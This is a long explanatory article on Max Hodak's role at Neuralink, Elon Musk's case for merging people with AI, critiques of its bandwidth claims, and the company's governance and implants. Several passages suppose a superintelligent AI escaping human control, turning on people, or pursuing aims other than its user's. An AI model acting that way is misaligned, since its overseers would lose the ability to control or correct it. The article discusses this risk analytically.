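# Max Hodak at Neuralink and the company's aim of joining people with AI

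## How Neuralink began and how Max Hodak joined it (2016-2017)

Max Hodak is an American biomedical engineer and entrepreneur. In 2016 he helped Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, found Neuralink, which builds implants that connect the brain to computers. Hodak ran Neuralink's daily operations as its president until spring 2021. That year he co-founded Science Corporation, whose retinal implant has let some blind people read again. Neuralink's first uses are medical, but Musk gave it a larger purpose from the start. He expects artificial intelligence to surpass human intelligence, and he wants people to connect to it closely enough to keep up. It is less clear how far Hodak shared this purpose, and the founding offers some of the earliest evidence.

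### What brain implants could do in 2016

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that connects a computer to the nervous system, to read signals from it or send signals into it. People who have lost the use of their limbs or voice can use one to steer a wheelchair, move a robotic arm, type on a screen or speak through a synthetic voice. The neuroscientist David Eagleman, who interviewed Hodak for Inner Cosmos' *What's the future of connecting our tech to our brains?* (2025), counts electrodes on the scalp as a BCI too, but they give little detail from outside the skull. To get more, surgeons have to put small metal electrodes into the brain tissue, where they can pick up the electrical signals of nearby neurons or deliver a pulse that makes them fire. Inserting an electrode also does harm, and Eagleman says that at the scale of a neuron it is like a tree trunk going in.

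In 2016 the standard device of this kind was the Utah Array, which researchers at the University of Utah developed in 1992. *Inside Neuralink, Elon Musk’s mysterious brain chip startup* (Kahn and Vanian, 2022) describes it as a tiny silicon square with 100 needles that surgeons push into the brain. Each needle can, in theory, record a single neuron. A wire connects the array to a boxy processing unit on top of the patient's skull, and a thick cable carries power in and data out.

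In *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, published on Wait But Why in April 2017, the blogger Tim Urban explains how an array of 100 needles lets a paralysed person move a cursor. He interviewed Musk and the founding team for the article. The array goes into the motor cortex, which sends commands for movement and usually still works after a spinal injury. Researchers ask the patient to try to move an arm to the right, then to the left, then at other speeds and angles. The arm stays still, but the neurons fire as if it were moving, and each neuron responds mainly to one kind of movement. In Urban's illustration, 38 electrodes detect firing when the patient tries to go right and 41 others when the patient tries to go left. Software learns which pattern goes with which intention and moves the cursor to match. According to Hodak, researchers first gave a person this kind of control in the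 late 1990s. By 2017, one quadriplegic woman had used an implant to drink from a mug with a robotic arm, and another had flown a fighter jet in a simulator.

So the principle worked, and the obstacles were scale and surgery. Nobody had had more than a couple of hundred electrodes in their brain at once, enough to follow about 500 of its some 86 billion neurons. Neuralink's team told Urban that an interface that could change the world would need to record a million neurons. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording had found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once doubled about every 7.4 years, a rate that would reach a million near the end of the century.

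The cable was also a problem because an infection can travel down a connector that passes through the scalp, Hodak explained in Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* (2026). Closing the skin requires electronics small enough to fit entirely inside the head and efficient enough not to heat the tissue around them. Hodak credits phone makers, who spent enormous sums on such electronics for their own reasons, with making this possible, and he regards the closed skin as Neuralink's first real advance. The rate of information coming out of the brain has improved less. Hodak said in Moonshots Podcast's *moonshots ep171 neuralink ai enhanced bodies transcript* (2025) that electrodes in the cortex, including Neuralink's, had reached five to seven bits per second, compared with about 40 for ordinary speech.

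### Hodak's route into the field

Hodak grew up programming and still calls software his deepest skill. He earned a degree in biomedical engineering at Duke University, where he set out to join the laboratory of Miguel Nicolelis, a pioneer of implants that let monkeys play simple video games without using their hands. The group did not usually take undergraduates, but Hodak got in through an independent study in the chemistry department, and from 2008 he worked there decoding the brain signals of primates. He told Duke Capital Partners' *Founder Spotlight* that classes were the least important part of his time at the university. He was also commuting to Silicon Valley and starting companies. The main one, Transcriptic, grew out of a college chore in which he had to press a button on a laboratory instrument every three hours for three days. Transcriptic put the instruments in one robotic laboratory,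 where scientists could run experiments by sending code over the internet. It reached millions of dollars in revenue, but Hodak says it did not fulfill its early promise and that he should have gone to work for somebody like Musk sooner.

Hodak told Y Combinator that the film *The Matrix* had a big effect on him. He reasoned that if a machine could feed the brain a world indistinguishable from the real one, then the brain is what matters, and engineers could in principle replace the rest. He knew in college that he wanted to work on brain interfaces, years before Neuralink existed, and his interest did not begin with worry about AI.

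### The email and the evening meetings

The offer came through Sam Altman, who had co-founded the AI company OpenAI with Musk. Hodak told the story in March 2026 to Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed him years before. One night in early 2016, Altman sent him an email with the subject line "crazy question", saying that Musk was starting a brain-computer interface company and asking who should run it. Hodak assumed that Altman was asking many people, and he first thought of recommending some friends at MIT. About an hour later, he wrote back to put himself forward. Altman introduced him to Musk, who already had the idea and the name Neuralink. Hodak believes other people had also been mentioning him to Musk.

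In the second half of 2016, a group with shifting membership met about one evening a week and gradually became the company. Several of the first members were people Hodak knew from Duke or through friends there. One was Tim Hanson, who had been a graduate student in the Nicolelis laboratory when Hodak worked for him as an undergraduate. Hanson and another friend had since moved to a professor's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, and the professor and a collaborator also joined the group. Hodak does not name the professor, but the description fits Philip Sabes, who ran a BCI laboratory there and became a co-founder. Musk told Urban that he had met more than 1,000 people to assemble the team. Both accounts can be true, since a wide search can still end in a small field where most of the candidates know one another.

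Hodak says Neuralink did not necessarily begin with a specific technical idea. The plan was to gather the smartest people Musk could find, give them enough money, and let them work out what made sense. Musk's remarks to Urban in early 2017 support this account, since he was still saying that the least invasive route might be a device that enters through an artery, like a heart stent, and unfolds among the brain's blood vessels. The group eventually agreed on thin polymer threads carrying electrodes instead.

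Hanson had come up with what Hodak calls the sewing machine idea, a way to get such threads into the brain. A flexible thread can move with the brain, so it should do less damage than a rigid needle, but it is too limp to push into tissue by itself. A machine can insert each thread with a hard, sharp needle, much as a sewing machine does with cloth. Neuralink later built a surgical robot that works this way, with a needle of tungsten-rhenium alloy and lenses that help it avoid blood vessels. By 2021 the implant had 64 threads with 16 electrodes on each, giving it 1,024 channels, or separate streams of signal, about ten times as many as the Utah Array.

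### What was driving the company

When Y Combinator's interviewer asked what those first conversations about connecting a computer to a brain were like, Hodak answered by talking about AI. Musk, he said, had seen what was coming much earlier and more clearly than most people, and had concluded that AI must not remain something separate from humanity. That was the "genuine motivating factor": finding a way for the technology to upgrade people so that it would not leave them behind. (The wording comes from a machine-made transcript, which misspells Hanson's name, so it may be off in small ways.)

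Hodak is describing Musk's motive here, and his use of the word "genuine" is some evidence that Musk did not add the talk of AI just to make a medical device company sound grander. Hodak took part in the early meetings, and he had little reason to flatter Musk, since he had been out of the company for almost five years when he spoke and had a rival business to run. He also finds the fear reasonable. He observed that humanity dominates the planet and keeps its closest living relatives in glass boxes so that they do not go extinct, which gives some grounds for thinking that a greater intelligence is dangerous. He did not say that this fear was why he answered Altman's email.

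Press reports from the time already described the AI motive. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news of Neuralink on 27 March 2017. Fortune's *Elon Musk’s New Startup Wants to Merge Human Brains With Computers* (2017) relayed that Neuralink had been registered in California as a "medical research" company in July 2016, and that Musk planned to pay for most of it himself. If the date is right, the company was registered at about the time the evening meetings began, before its founders had agreed on what to build. Two days after the news broke, Anderson (2017), in *Elon Musk's latest target*, wrote that the company aimed to treat neural disorders and perhaps one day to put humanity on a more even footing with superintelligent computers.

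Musk was in a hurry as well. When Urban asked why he had chosen brain interfaces over genetics, Musk replied that genetics was too slow, since a human takes twenty years to grow up. Urban wrote that other people working on brain interfaces had many different motives, but he rarely met one who felt any urgency.

### When Hodak joined

Hodak is considered a 2016 co-founder of Neuralink, but he was still with Transcriptic when the news came out. The Washington Times (2017) identified him as being from Transcriptic and quoted him as a "member of the founding team". GeekWire repeated his comment to the *Journal* that the venture was still "embryonic". He says he stepped down as Transcriptic's chief executive in 2017 to join Neuralink.

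In 2025, Hodak said he had spent about four and a half years at Neuralink. He left in spring 2021, which would put his start in autumn 2016, when the group was meeting in the evenings. A start in 2017 would make it roughly four years. Duke Capital Partners also puts his presidency at four and a half years, but its profile dates his founding of Neuralink to 2016 in one paragraph and to after he left Transcriptic in 2017 in another. Most likely, he joined the founding group in the second half of 2016 while keeping his old job, then moved to Neuralink full-time during 2017. He was 28 when he took charge of operations.

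### Nine founders and several aims

Musk had eight co-founders, and Contrary Research lists them all. Their backgrounds show how many trades an implant of this kind needs.

| Co-founder | Background |
|---|---|
| Max Hodak | Software, primate BCI research, Transcriptic |
| Tim Hanson | Surgical robotics for implants in animals, microfabrication |
| Philip Sabes | BCI research at the University of California, San Francisco |
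| Tim Gardner | Implants in songbirds, at Boston University |
| Dongjin (DJ) Seo | "Neural dust": tiny ultrasound sensors that record brain activity |
| Paul Merolla | Brain-inspired computer chips, at IBM |
| Vanessa Tolosa | Microfabrication and materials that the body tolerates |
| Benjamin Rapoport | Neurosurgery |

Sabes and Gardner gave up tenured posts to join Neuralink. Musk told Urban he had looked for people who fully supported the company's larger mission and cared more about industrial results than about academic papers.

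Hanson remembers less agreement than that. "Each of the cofounders wanted something different," he told Kahn and Vanian, who spoke to half a dozen former employees for their *Fortune* article. Hanson and one other founder leaned towards basic science, while others wanted to use BCIs to treat disease. Kahn and Vanian write that Hodak thought treatment important but wanted a device with broad appeal. Musk saw medicine as one part of the work, but his ultimate goal was a device that would give healthy people new powers. Musk's own statements in 2017 fit this description. He hoped to have a product for severe brain injuries on the market in about four years, and thought that people with no disability might be using the technology in eight to ten.

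The evidence about Hodak is thinner. Hanson spoke on the record, but most of the other former employees asked for anonymity and Hodak declined to give a statement, so "broad appeal" is the reporters' summary of what he wanted, not his own phrase. That summary puts him closer to Musk than to the founders who were there for the science or for the patients, but it doesn't show that he shared Musk's reasons. He had wanted to build brain interfaces since college, with *The Matrix* in mind, and could have wanted healthy people to use them whether or not AI was about to overtake humans.

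## Musk's argument that people must connect to AI to keep pace with it

Musk was making this argument in public before Neuralink was incorporated. In June 2016 he spoke at the Code Conference, a technology event in California, and predicted that AI would leave people behind intellectually "by a lot", as Nautilus' *Will This “Neural Lace” Brain Implant Help Us Compete with AI?* (2016) reported. He thought that even if things went well, AI would treat people much as people treat their pets. ScienceAlert quoted him: "I don't love the idea of being a house cat, but what's the solution?"

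Musk's solution was a "neural lace", a term from the science fiction of Iain M. Banks. The South China Morning Post quoted him describing it as a "high-bandwidth neural interface with your digital self". (Bandwidth is the rate at which a connection carries information.) The brain's limbic system, which handles emotion and appetite, already works alongside the cortex, which does most of the reasoning, and he said a digital layer could work alongside both.

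Musk gave the fullest version of this argument to Tim Urban in the Wait But Why interview of April 2017. Two years earlier, he had told Urban that people should not build superintelligent AI at all. By 2017 he had given up on preventing it, because his warnings were having no effect, and had decided to help develop it well. He intended OpenAI to keep the technology from falling to a single owner, and Neuralink to guard against the danger that the AI itself might escape human control.

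Musk told Urban that people are already a kind of cyborg, since leaving a phone behind feels like missing a limb. But the connection between person and phone is slow, a "tiny straw", and it got worse when people switched from typing with ten fingers to two thumbs. He argued that a fast AI would find people too slow to talk to and would go its own way. The more separate and "other" it was, the more likely it would be to turn on them. With a close enough connection, he said, the AI would feel like part of the person. He conceded that becoming the AI's house cat would be a relatively good outcome.

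In November 2018, Musk said in the interview for Axios' *Elon Musk* that symbiosis with AI was Neuralink's "long-term aspiration". He gave more weight to politics than before, saying he wanted a "democratization of intelligence" so that governments and large corporations would not have it to themselves. In July 2020 he summarized the argument in a tweet, "If you can't beat em, join em", and called it Neuralink's mission statement.

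By 2024, Musk was worried about friendly AI too. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it would get bored waiting for people to finish a sentence, and that talking to them would be like talking to a tree. He repeated the comparison in a September 2026 interview with China's state broadcaster. He put peak human bandwidth at about 100 bits per second and that of computers in the trillions, according to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026). He said any technology that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment between people and machines, meaning how well the machines' aims match human ones.

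Two weeks later, Musk seemed less concerned about keeping people involved. He has long warned that humanity may be only the "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system. In October, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could* (2026) reported that he now saw this as a possible success if it spread superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still had concerns about safety. This is hard to reconcile with symbiosis, because a bootloader has nothing left to do once the main system is running.

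### The argument in steps

Taken together, the statements up to September 2026 amount to roughly this:

1. AI will become far more intelligent than people, and nobody is going to stop its development.
2. People may then lose control of it, or a few people may use it to dominate the rest.
3. People already extend their minds with phones and computers, but they send information out too slowly to work closely with a fast AI.
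4. A fast enough brain implant would remove this limit, and the AI would then become part of its user.
5. If billions of people had such implants, no single person or AI could dominate.

There is also a deadline, since Musk told Urban that superintelligence must not get too far ahead of the implants.

The first step has held up well so far. In 2017, when AI had just beaten the best players of the board game Go, Musk predicted that it would also win at video games such as Dota 2, where a player has far more options. OpenAI's system beat that game's world champions two years later. Musk offers the second step only as a possibility. It is a good reason for precautions, but a person could accept it and still prefer regulation or AI safety research to brain implants. The case for implants depends on the last three steps and the deadline.

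### Is slow output the real limit?

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, think Musk has misjudged where the bottleneck is. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they reviewed measurements spanning most of a century and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, almost regardless of the task.

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, and Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task. Their main example is an advanced typist who copies out 120 words a minute, or two words a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, far less than the number of keys on a keyboard would suggest. So the typist's rate is:

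2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

How hard the typist hits the keys does not count, because the text comes out the same.

To test whether slow fingers hide a faster mind, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate the two. In blindfold speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it, taking in just under 12 bits per second. The senses gather roughly a billion bits per second, and Zheng and Meister do not know why so little of that affects behaviour.

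"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" calls the belief that people think much faster than they can communicate "the Musk illusion". A person could think any of a thousand things in the next second, and so feels able to think them all, but can only think them one at a time. The paper predicts that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggests that he could use a telephone instead of a brain implant.

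The figure of 10 bits per second is contested, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes. That paper cites a rate of 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages, which also appears in Zheng and Meister's own table. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer of the *New York Times* (2024) that the total would be far higher if it included unconscious signals, but he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Paradromics, which makes a rival implant and so has a stake in the answer, questions in *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs* whether 10 bits per second captures everything.

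None of this helps Musk's argument much. He told Urban that an implant should improve output by "many orders of magnitude", which would require people to think far faster than they can type or speak. But his own peak figure of 100 bits per second is only ten times Zheng and Meister's. In a chart in Urban's article, the neuroscientist Moran Cerf puts thinking at 30 bits per second. If that is right, a perfect implant would make a fast typist about three times faster.

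Musk's best evidence for a hidden reserve of thought is the mental image. He told Urban that he could picture a bouquet of flowers very clearly but would need a lot of words to give a rough idea of it. He argues that language compresses thought and loses much of it, and that two people with implants could skip the compression. Zheng and Meister's discussion of vision suggests that the bouquet may be less detailed than it feels. People feel that they see a whole scene in sharp detail because they find detail wherever they look, yet dinner guests who close their eyes can recount surprisingly little of the scene in front of them. Applying this to mental images is an argument by analogy, and the size of any hidden reserve is an open empirical question.

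More electrodes would not solve the bandwidth problem. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) separates three quantities that are often lumped together as "bandwidth": the neural activity a device can record, the part of it that software can decode, and the part that the person confirms they meant to express. The first is already far larger than the last. A conventional radio like the one in Neuralink's implant can send about a million bits per second on about 10 milliwatts of power, according to *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026). Hodak puts the rate that users get from implants in the cortex at five to seven bits per second.

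Confirming takes time because the brain prepares much that a person never chooses to say or do. A word can be active in the language system while the person settles on a different one, and people cancel movements they have begun to prepare. Software that predicts the intended word can save some effort. Jiang expects real gains from it, but also expects the person's own choices to become the limit. Musk has accepted that the user must choose what to send, which means the implant can send things no faster than its user can decide to send them. When Urban asked whether everyone would be able to read his thoughts, Musk assured him that nothing would go out unless he willed it.

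Sending information into the brain is an even weaker reason for surgery. In *Superintelligence* (2014), published two years before Neuralink was founded, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the eye already sends nearly 10 million bits per second to a visual cortex well equipped to interpret them. He doubted that an implant would give healthy people much that a device outside the skull could not.

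These objections have much less force for people who cannot speak or move, since their output really is blocked.

### Would a faster connection give the AI its user's goals?

Musk thinks that if the connection did become fast, the AI would be safer because it would no longer be a separate thing with aims of its own. This argument, like his 2026 remark about alignment, is reasonable if the danger is that the AI misunderstands its user. A user who can explain a wish in more detail and correct mistakes sooner is more likely to get what they want. But an AI could understand its user perfectly and still pursue something else, because its aims come from how its developers trained it, and a faster connection does not change them.

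The comparison with the brain hides this difficulty. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together, share a body and die together, whereas the AI in Urban's account of Musk's plan runs in the cloud and could outlast any user. Even the cortex and the limbic system conflict, and Urban gives the example of somebody eating a ninth sweet in a row against the judgement of the planning part of the brain. In Musk's version of the comparison, the person takes the limbic system's place beneath a much cleverer AI, which leaves open which of them would be in charge.

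An implant that can write to the brain also gives outsiders access to it. Urban warned that a hacker might change somebody's vote or even their identity without their knowing. An AI with its own aims would have the same access, so the fourth step of the argument could make the danger in the second step worse. Musk's assurance that a person would have to will a thought to be transmitted doesn't cover signals sent into the brain.

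Urban had trouble with the idea. He wrote that he could see for brief moments how the AI would be him, but then it would go back to being something he was communicating with. Neuralink's demonstrations so far look like communication with a separate assistant that takes instructions. Губайловский's *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли* describes a participant in the company's speech trial summoning Grok, an AI agent, by thought and giving it a task. That could matter a great deal to somebody who has lost the ability to speak.

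Urban also pointed out to Musk that computers would still think vastly faster than people, with or without implants. Musk agreed that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct", and asked why anyone would go in another direction. By his own later numbers, raising a person's rate of communication from 100 bits per second to a million would still leave an AI, at a trillion bits per second, a million times faster. If talking to people now is like talking to trees for an AI, it isn't obvious that this increase in speed would be enough to hold its interest.

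### Would implants spread the power?

Musk explained the last step of his argument to Urban with a comparison to Superman. If everyone came from the planet Krypton, nobody would have an advantage, but a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a problem. Musk imagined billions of people, each joined to an AI, making decisions about the future together.

People with access to an AI don't necessarily control it, though. If the AI runs in the cloud, whoever owns the computers can alter it or switch it off, and a person with an implant depends on that owner more closely than before. Similarly, billions of people carry phones, but a handful of companies control the software on them. The implants also would not reach everyone at once, as Urban expected the first healthy buyers to be pretty rich.

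Another objection comes from Musk's own warning, in the Axios interview, that somebody could already build a swarm of assassin drones for very little money, using a face-recognition chip and a standard drone. This is frightening because so many people could do it. A world full of Supermen is stable only if defending is about as easy as attacking, and his drone example suggests that it may not be.

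### Would the implants arrive in time?

Musk's forecasts have run late. On 21 April 2017, *Elon Musk Outlines His Mission to Link Human Brains With Computers* (Toh, 2017) reported that he was aiming for a medical product in four years, by 2021. Neuralink first implanted its device in a person on 28 January 2024, almost seven years after the forecast. The patient, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident at a lake in 2016. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed the electrode threads into his motor cortex. The implant lets him move a cursor with his mind.

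That was a trial, and Neuralink still has no product. In November 2026 the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed its first pivotal trial, a later-stage study whose results could support an application to sell the device. Dent (2026) reported the news on 26 November in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*. ALS is a disease that gradually takes away movement and speech. Neuralink counted "30+ participants" to date, but Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains investigational.

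Musk's 2017 forecast implied that people with no disability would be able to use an interface between 2025 and 2027, though he said this depended heavily on regulators and on how well the devices worked in patients. In 2018 he told Axios that a working interface was probably "on the order of a decade" away. Neuralink may still meet the 2018 forecast in some form, but not on the scale his argument needs.

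Thirty-odd people in 34 months is about one implant a month, and Musk's plan calls for billions. The pace of a trial is a poor guide to later demand, so it would be unfair to extrapolate from it. Urban, who expected people to get used to brain implants, pointed to laser eye surgery, which went from about 20,000 patients a year to two million in two decades. The same growth would take a dozen implants a year to 1,200 over the same period. Musk saw the problem early and told Urban that the operation would have to become automatic, like laser eye surgery, because neurosurgeons are too few and too expensive. The robot that operated on Arbaugh is a step towards this, although a surgeon still had to open the skull. Ramez Naam, a novelist with a technical background who writes about brain implants, told Urban that it might be 50 years before people began to get them for reasons other than disability.

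The delay may not matter if superintelligence is a century away. But Musk started Neuralink because he thought it was much closer, and the sooner it arrives, the less his implants can help people keep pace with it.

### How the company describes its purpose

Musk once offered "If you can't beat em, join em" as the company's mission statement, but Neuralink's own statement does not mention AI. The company says it wants to build a general brain interface to "restore autonomy to those with unmet medical needs today and unlock human potential tomorrow". When it announced its pivotal trial, it also focused on patients, and invited people with ALS to see whether they were eligible.

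Neuralink's medical wording can fit with Musk's larger aim of joining people with AI. The neurosurgery researcher Shaun Patel told MIT Technology Review that anyone with ambitions like Musk's must first show a solution to a medical need, which also gives them a chance to develop the batteries and other parts that a more futuristic device would require. In 2017, Musk also forecast that patients would come before other users. The medical wording is therefore poor evidence that he has dropped the larger aim. But under that wording, an engineer or executive could work towards everything in Neuralink's official mission, including implants for healthy people, without believing that implants would protect anyone from AI.

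## Hodak as president of Neuralink, and his departure (2017-2021)

Hodak worked under that mission until spring 2021. He ran Neuralink day to day, but Musk made the major decisions, so what the company built in those years reflects Musk's wishes more than Hodak's.

### Who was in charge

Former employees said in *Neuralink's leader suddenly departed last year* (Kahn and Vanian, 2022) that Musk had the final call on strategy, products and timelines. Hodak had the most start-up experience of the scientific co-founders, and Hanson recalled that Hodak was clearly running the company.

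Musk was busy with Tesla and SpaceX. He visited Neuralink about once a week at first and later about twice a quarter, often for no more than a few hours. After these visits, Hodak often told staff to change priorities, sometimes abruptly. Between visits, senior managers struggled to get Musk's attention even though they needed his approval for major decisions. Musk also encouraged junior employees to email him their complaints, bypassing their managers. Former employees said that Hodak mostly carried out Musk's decisions on major company actions (Kahn, 2022, *Elon Musk’s brain-implant startup Neuralink may have misled regulators*).

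The company's paperwork, however, named Jared Birchall, a wealth manager who runs Musk's family office. Some of the entries come from Form D, a notice a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when it sells shares privately.

| Document | Whom Neuralink listed |
|---|---|
| Registration, 2016 | Birchall as chief executive, chief financial officer and president |
| Form D, 2017 | Birchall as executive officer, director and president |
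| Form D, 2019 | Birchall as executive officer, director and secretary; Hodak as executive officer |
| Form D, August 2021 | Musk as executive officer |

Former employees said Birchall made no decisions at Neuralink, and one called the use of his name "a legal convenience".

Neuralink also had a reason to keep Musk's name off its list of executives. In 2018 he settled SEC charges that he had misled Tesla's investors about a plan to take the company private. The settlement was likely to make him a "bad actor" under securities law, which would have stopped his private companies from raising venture capital without registering the shares. Neuralink asked the SEC for a waiver. In a letter dated 28 September, its lawyer, former SEC commissioner Roel Campos, wrote that Musk "has no executive or management role at Neuralink" and was neither an officer nor a director. The SEC granted the waiver on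 16 October.

Under SEC guidance, anyone who performs a chief executive's policymaking role is an executive officer, whatever their title. If the former employees are right, Musk met that test. Some securities lawyers told Kahn that the letter was probably misleading. Stephen Diamond, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thought the SEC probably knew about Musk's influence. He pointed out that the agency had other grounds for the waiver, since the misconduct concerned an unrelated company. Neuralink and Campos did not respond to Kahn's questions.

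The 2021 filing supports the employees' version. Hodak had left by then, and Neuralink listed Musk as its executive officer, although former employees said Musk's role had not changed since he set up the company.

### The device of 2019

Neuralink described its first system in *An Integrated Brain-Machine Interface Platform With Thousands of Channels* (Musk, 2019), a white paper it released at a launch event that July. Kahn and Vanian write that other leaders had to talk Musk into publishing because he thought his engineers should produce products, not papers. He then became the paper's only named author, which annoyed the researchers. The paper is about helping patients and does not mention AI.

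Each thread is a strip of flexible plastic with gold wiring sealed inside. It is about 20 millimetres long, 4 to 6 thousandths of a millimetre thick, and carries 32 electrodes. The largest version had 96 threads, for a total of 3,072 electrodes. Earlier interfaces for people had used no more than 256 electrodes.

Each thread ends in a tiny loop. The robot finds the loop with its cameras, hooks it with the needle and pushes needle and thread into the brain together. It then pulls the needle out so quickly that the thread slips off and stays in the brain. Software plans the insertion points so that the threads do not tangle or hit blood vessels, and the surgeon can adjust each point. The robot can insert six threads, or 192 electrodes, a minute on its automatic setting. In 19 operations on rats, it inserted 87% of the threads successfully. The surgeons stopped to steer around very small vessels,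 which slowed the rate to about 30 electrodes a minute, and insertion took 45 minutes on average.

The signals at the electrodes are weaker than ten millionths of a volt, and carrying thousands of them out separately would take an impractical number of wires. Neuralink therefore designed a chip that amplifies 256 signals and converts them to digital data, and put 12 of these chips in the largest device. Software searched each signal for spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire.

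Many of the electrodes recorded no spikes. In one rat, 43% of the 1,280 implanted electrodes recorded spikes, and neighbouring electrodes often recorded the same spikes. The average over 19 operations was 46%, but the white paper's abstract gives only the best result, "up to 70%".

This device also still had a cable, a USB-C connection that Neuralink kept in order to collect all the raw data. The chip took 19,300 samples a second on each channel, at 10 bits a sample. For an implant with 1,024 channels, that comes to:

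1,024 channels × 19,300 samples per second × 10 bits = about 198 million bits per second

Conventional Bluetooth carries about three million bits per second, which is too slow for the raw signal. A wireless implant therefore has to pick out the useful part of the signal inside the head and send only that, using very little power.

Neuralink had assembled the parts better than anyone before it, but had not invented all of them. In Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Secretive Brain Tech Company Debuts a Sophisticated Neural Implant*, Ken Shepard, an engineer at Columbia University, said that any future interface would need flexible electrodes, miniature electronics and a fully wireless connection, and that Neuralink had made significant progress on the first two. Matt Angle, who runs the rival company Paradromics, was less surprised by the technology, since Sabes and Hanson had done related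 work at the University of California, San Francisco. He also warned that polymer electrodes wear out sooner in the body than inorganic ones. High electrode counts had already been achieved in animals with the Neuropixel, a rigid probe from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and its partners, which had nearly 1,000 recording sites on a single tip and could follow more than 500 neurons in a mouse.

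### What Hodak said at the launch

Hodak made his most prominent public appearance as president at the launch on 16 July 2019, in a San Francisco planetarium. Musk repeated his argument for symbiosis with AI there and added that nobody would have to take part.

In Lopatto's *Elon Musk unveils Neuralink’s plans for brain-reading ‘threads’*, Hodak admitted that he had not been sure at first that "this technology was a good idea", and said that Musk had convinced him it was possible. He also said that Neuralink had not come "out of nowhere" and was building on a long history of academic research. In SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is almost ready to start reading human minds* (2019), he described that history in medical terms, citing robotic arms for paralysed people and implants for Parkinson's disease.

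He also said the first patient would get four chips and later users might have up to ten, according to Discover. A unit behind the ear would hold the battery, and an iPhone app would control the system. Neuralink planned to apply to the FDA for an early feasibility study, a small first trial of a new device, but had not yet been through the process. When asked about outside software for the implant, Musk said there might one day be an app store, and Hodak ruled out apps funded by advertising. Inverse's *Neuralink* also quotes him as wishing the company "didn't have to work with animals".

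None of these remarks is about AI, and the coverage of Hodak's years as president contains no statement by him on the subject. He may have discussed it on stage without being quoted. But AI was the most sensational part of the evening, and reporters quoted Musk on it at length, so some of them would probably have quoted the company's president if he had made the same argument.

The event also showed how little control Hodak had over the company's message. During the question session, Musk announced that a monkey had controlled a computer with its brain. Hodak, on stage with him, admitted he "didn't realize we were running that result today", as quoted in KQED's *Elon Musk’s Latest Startup Wants to Test Brain-Reading Sensors in Paralyzed Patients*. Neuralink gave no evidence for the result that night.

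### The pigs and the monkey

Dezeen's *Elon Musk unveils new Neuralink brain implant design* reported that by August 2020 Neuralink had replaced the four chips and the unit behind the ear with a single disc, the Link, which measured 23 by 8 millimetres. The disc filled a hole in the skull, sat flush under the scalp and charged wirelessly. It had 1,024 electrodes, a third as many as the largest device for rats, but it no longer needed a cable.

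Musk presented the implant in a livestream with pigs that had received it. The implants transmitted signals from the pigs' neurons by radio as the animals moved around their pens. He also showed a recording of a pig on a treadmill while software used the signals to predict the position of its joints. Andrew Jackson, a professor of neural interfaces at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2020) that 1,024 channels was "not that impressive these days". He was more impressed by the robot, and called the electronics that relayed the data wirelessly state of the art.

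On 8 April 2021 Neuralink released a video of Pager, a nine-year-old macaque, playing the video game Pong with his mind. He had a Link on each side of his brain, which gave 2,048 channels in the areas that control the hands and arms. Gizmodo explains how the researchers prepared him:

1. Pager used a joystick to move a cursor to a lit square, and got banana smoothie through a straw when he succeeded.
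2. The implants recorded his neurons while he did this, to train the same kind of software that paralysed patients use.
3. After a few minutes of calibration, the software could predict the movements he intended, and it moved the cursor without the joystick.

Monkeys in other laboratories had played a similar game through implants since at least 2002, and Kahn and Vanian credit Nicolelis, in whose laboratory Hodak had trained, as the first to perfect the technique. A paralysed man, Matthew Nagle, played Pong with an implant in 2006. Paul Nuyujukian, who heads a BCI laboratory at Stanford University, was impressed by Neuralink's equipment, which recorded more than 20 times as many channels as earlier systems, processed the signals on the implant's chip and sent them to a phone over Bluetooth.

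Hodak has since taken much the same view. In December 2025 he told TechCrunch (*After Neuralink, Max Hodak is building something even wilder*) that it was fair to criticise BCI companies for doing no new neuroscience, since people had been decoding cursor movements for 30 years. He credits Neuralink for the sealed implant instead.

### An interface made of living neurons

The public demonstrations all used threads, but Neuralink was also working on an interface that used living cells. On 17 November 2026 it received a US patent called "Cell-based Brain-machine Interface", which lists Hodak among 12 inventors. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) dates the first application to September 2021, about five months after he left. A US patent has to name the people who conceived the invention, so Hodak almost certainly contributed while he was at the company.

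A surgeon lays neurons prepared outside the body on the surface of the brain. Over several weeks, they grow fibres down into it and connect with its own neurons. Genetic changes make the added neurons glow when they are active, so a camera can read them, or respond to light, so a lamp can switch them on. Nothing hard enters the brain, whereas with threads each additional electrode displaces a little more tissue, which limits how many can be added.

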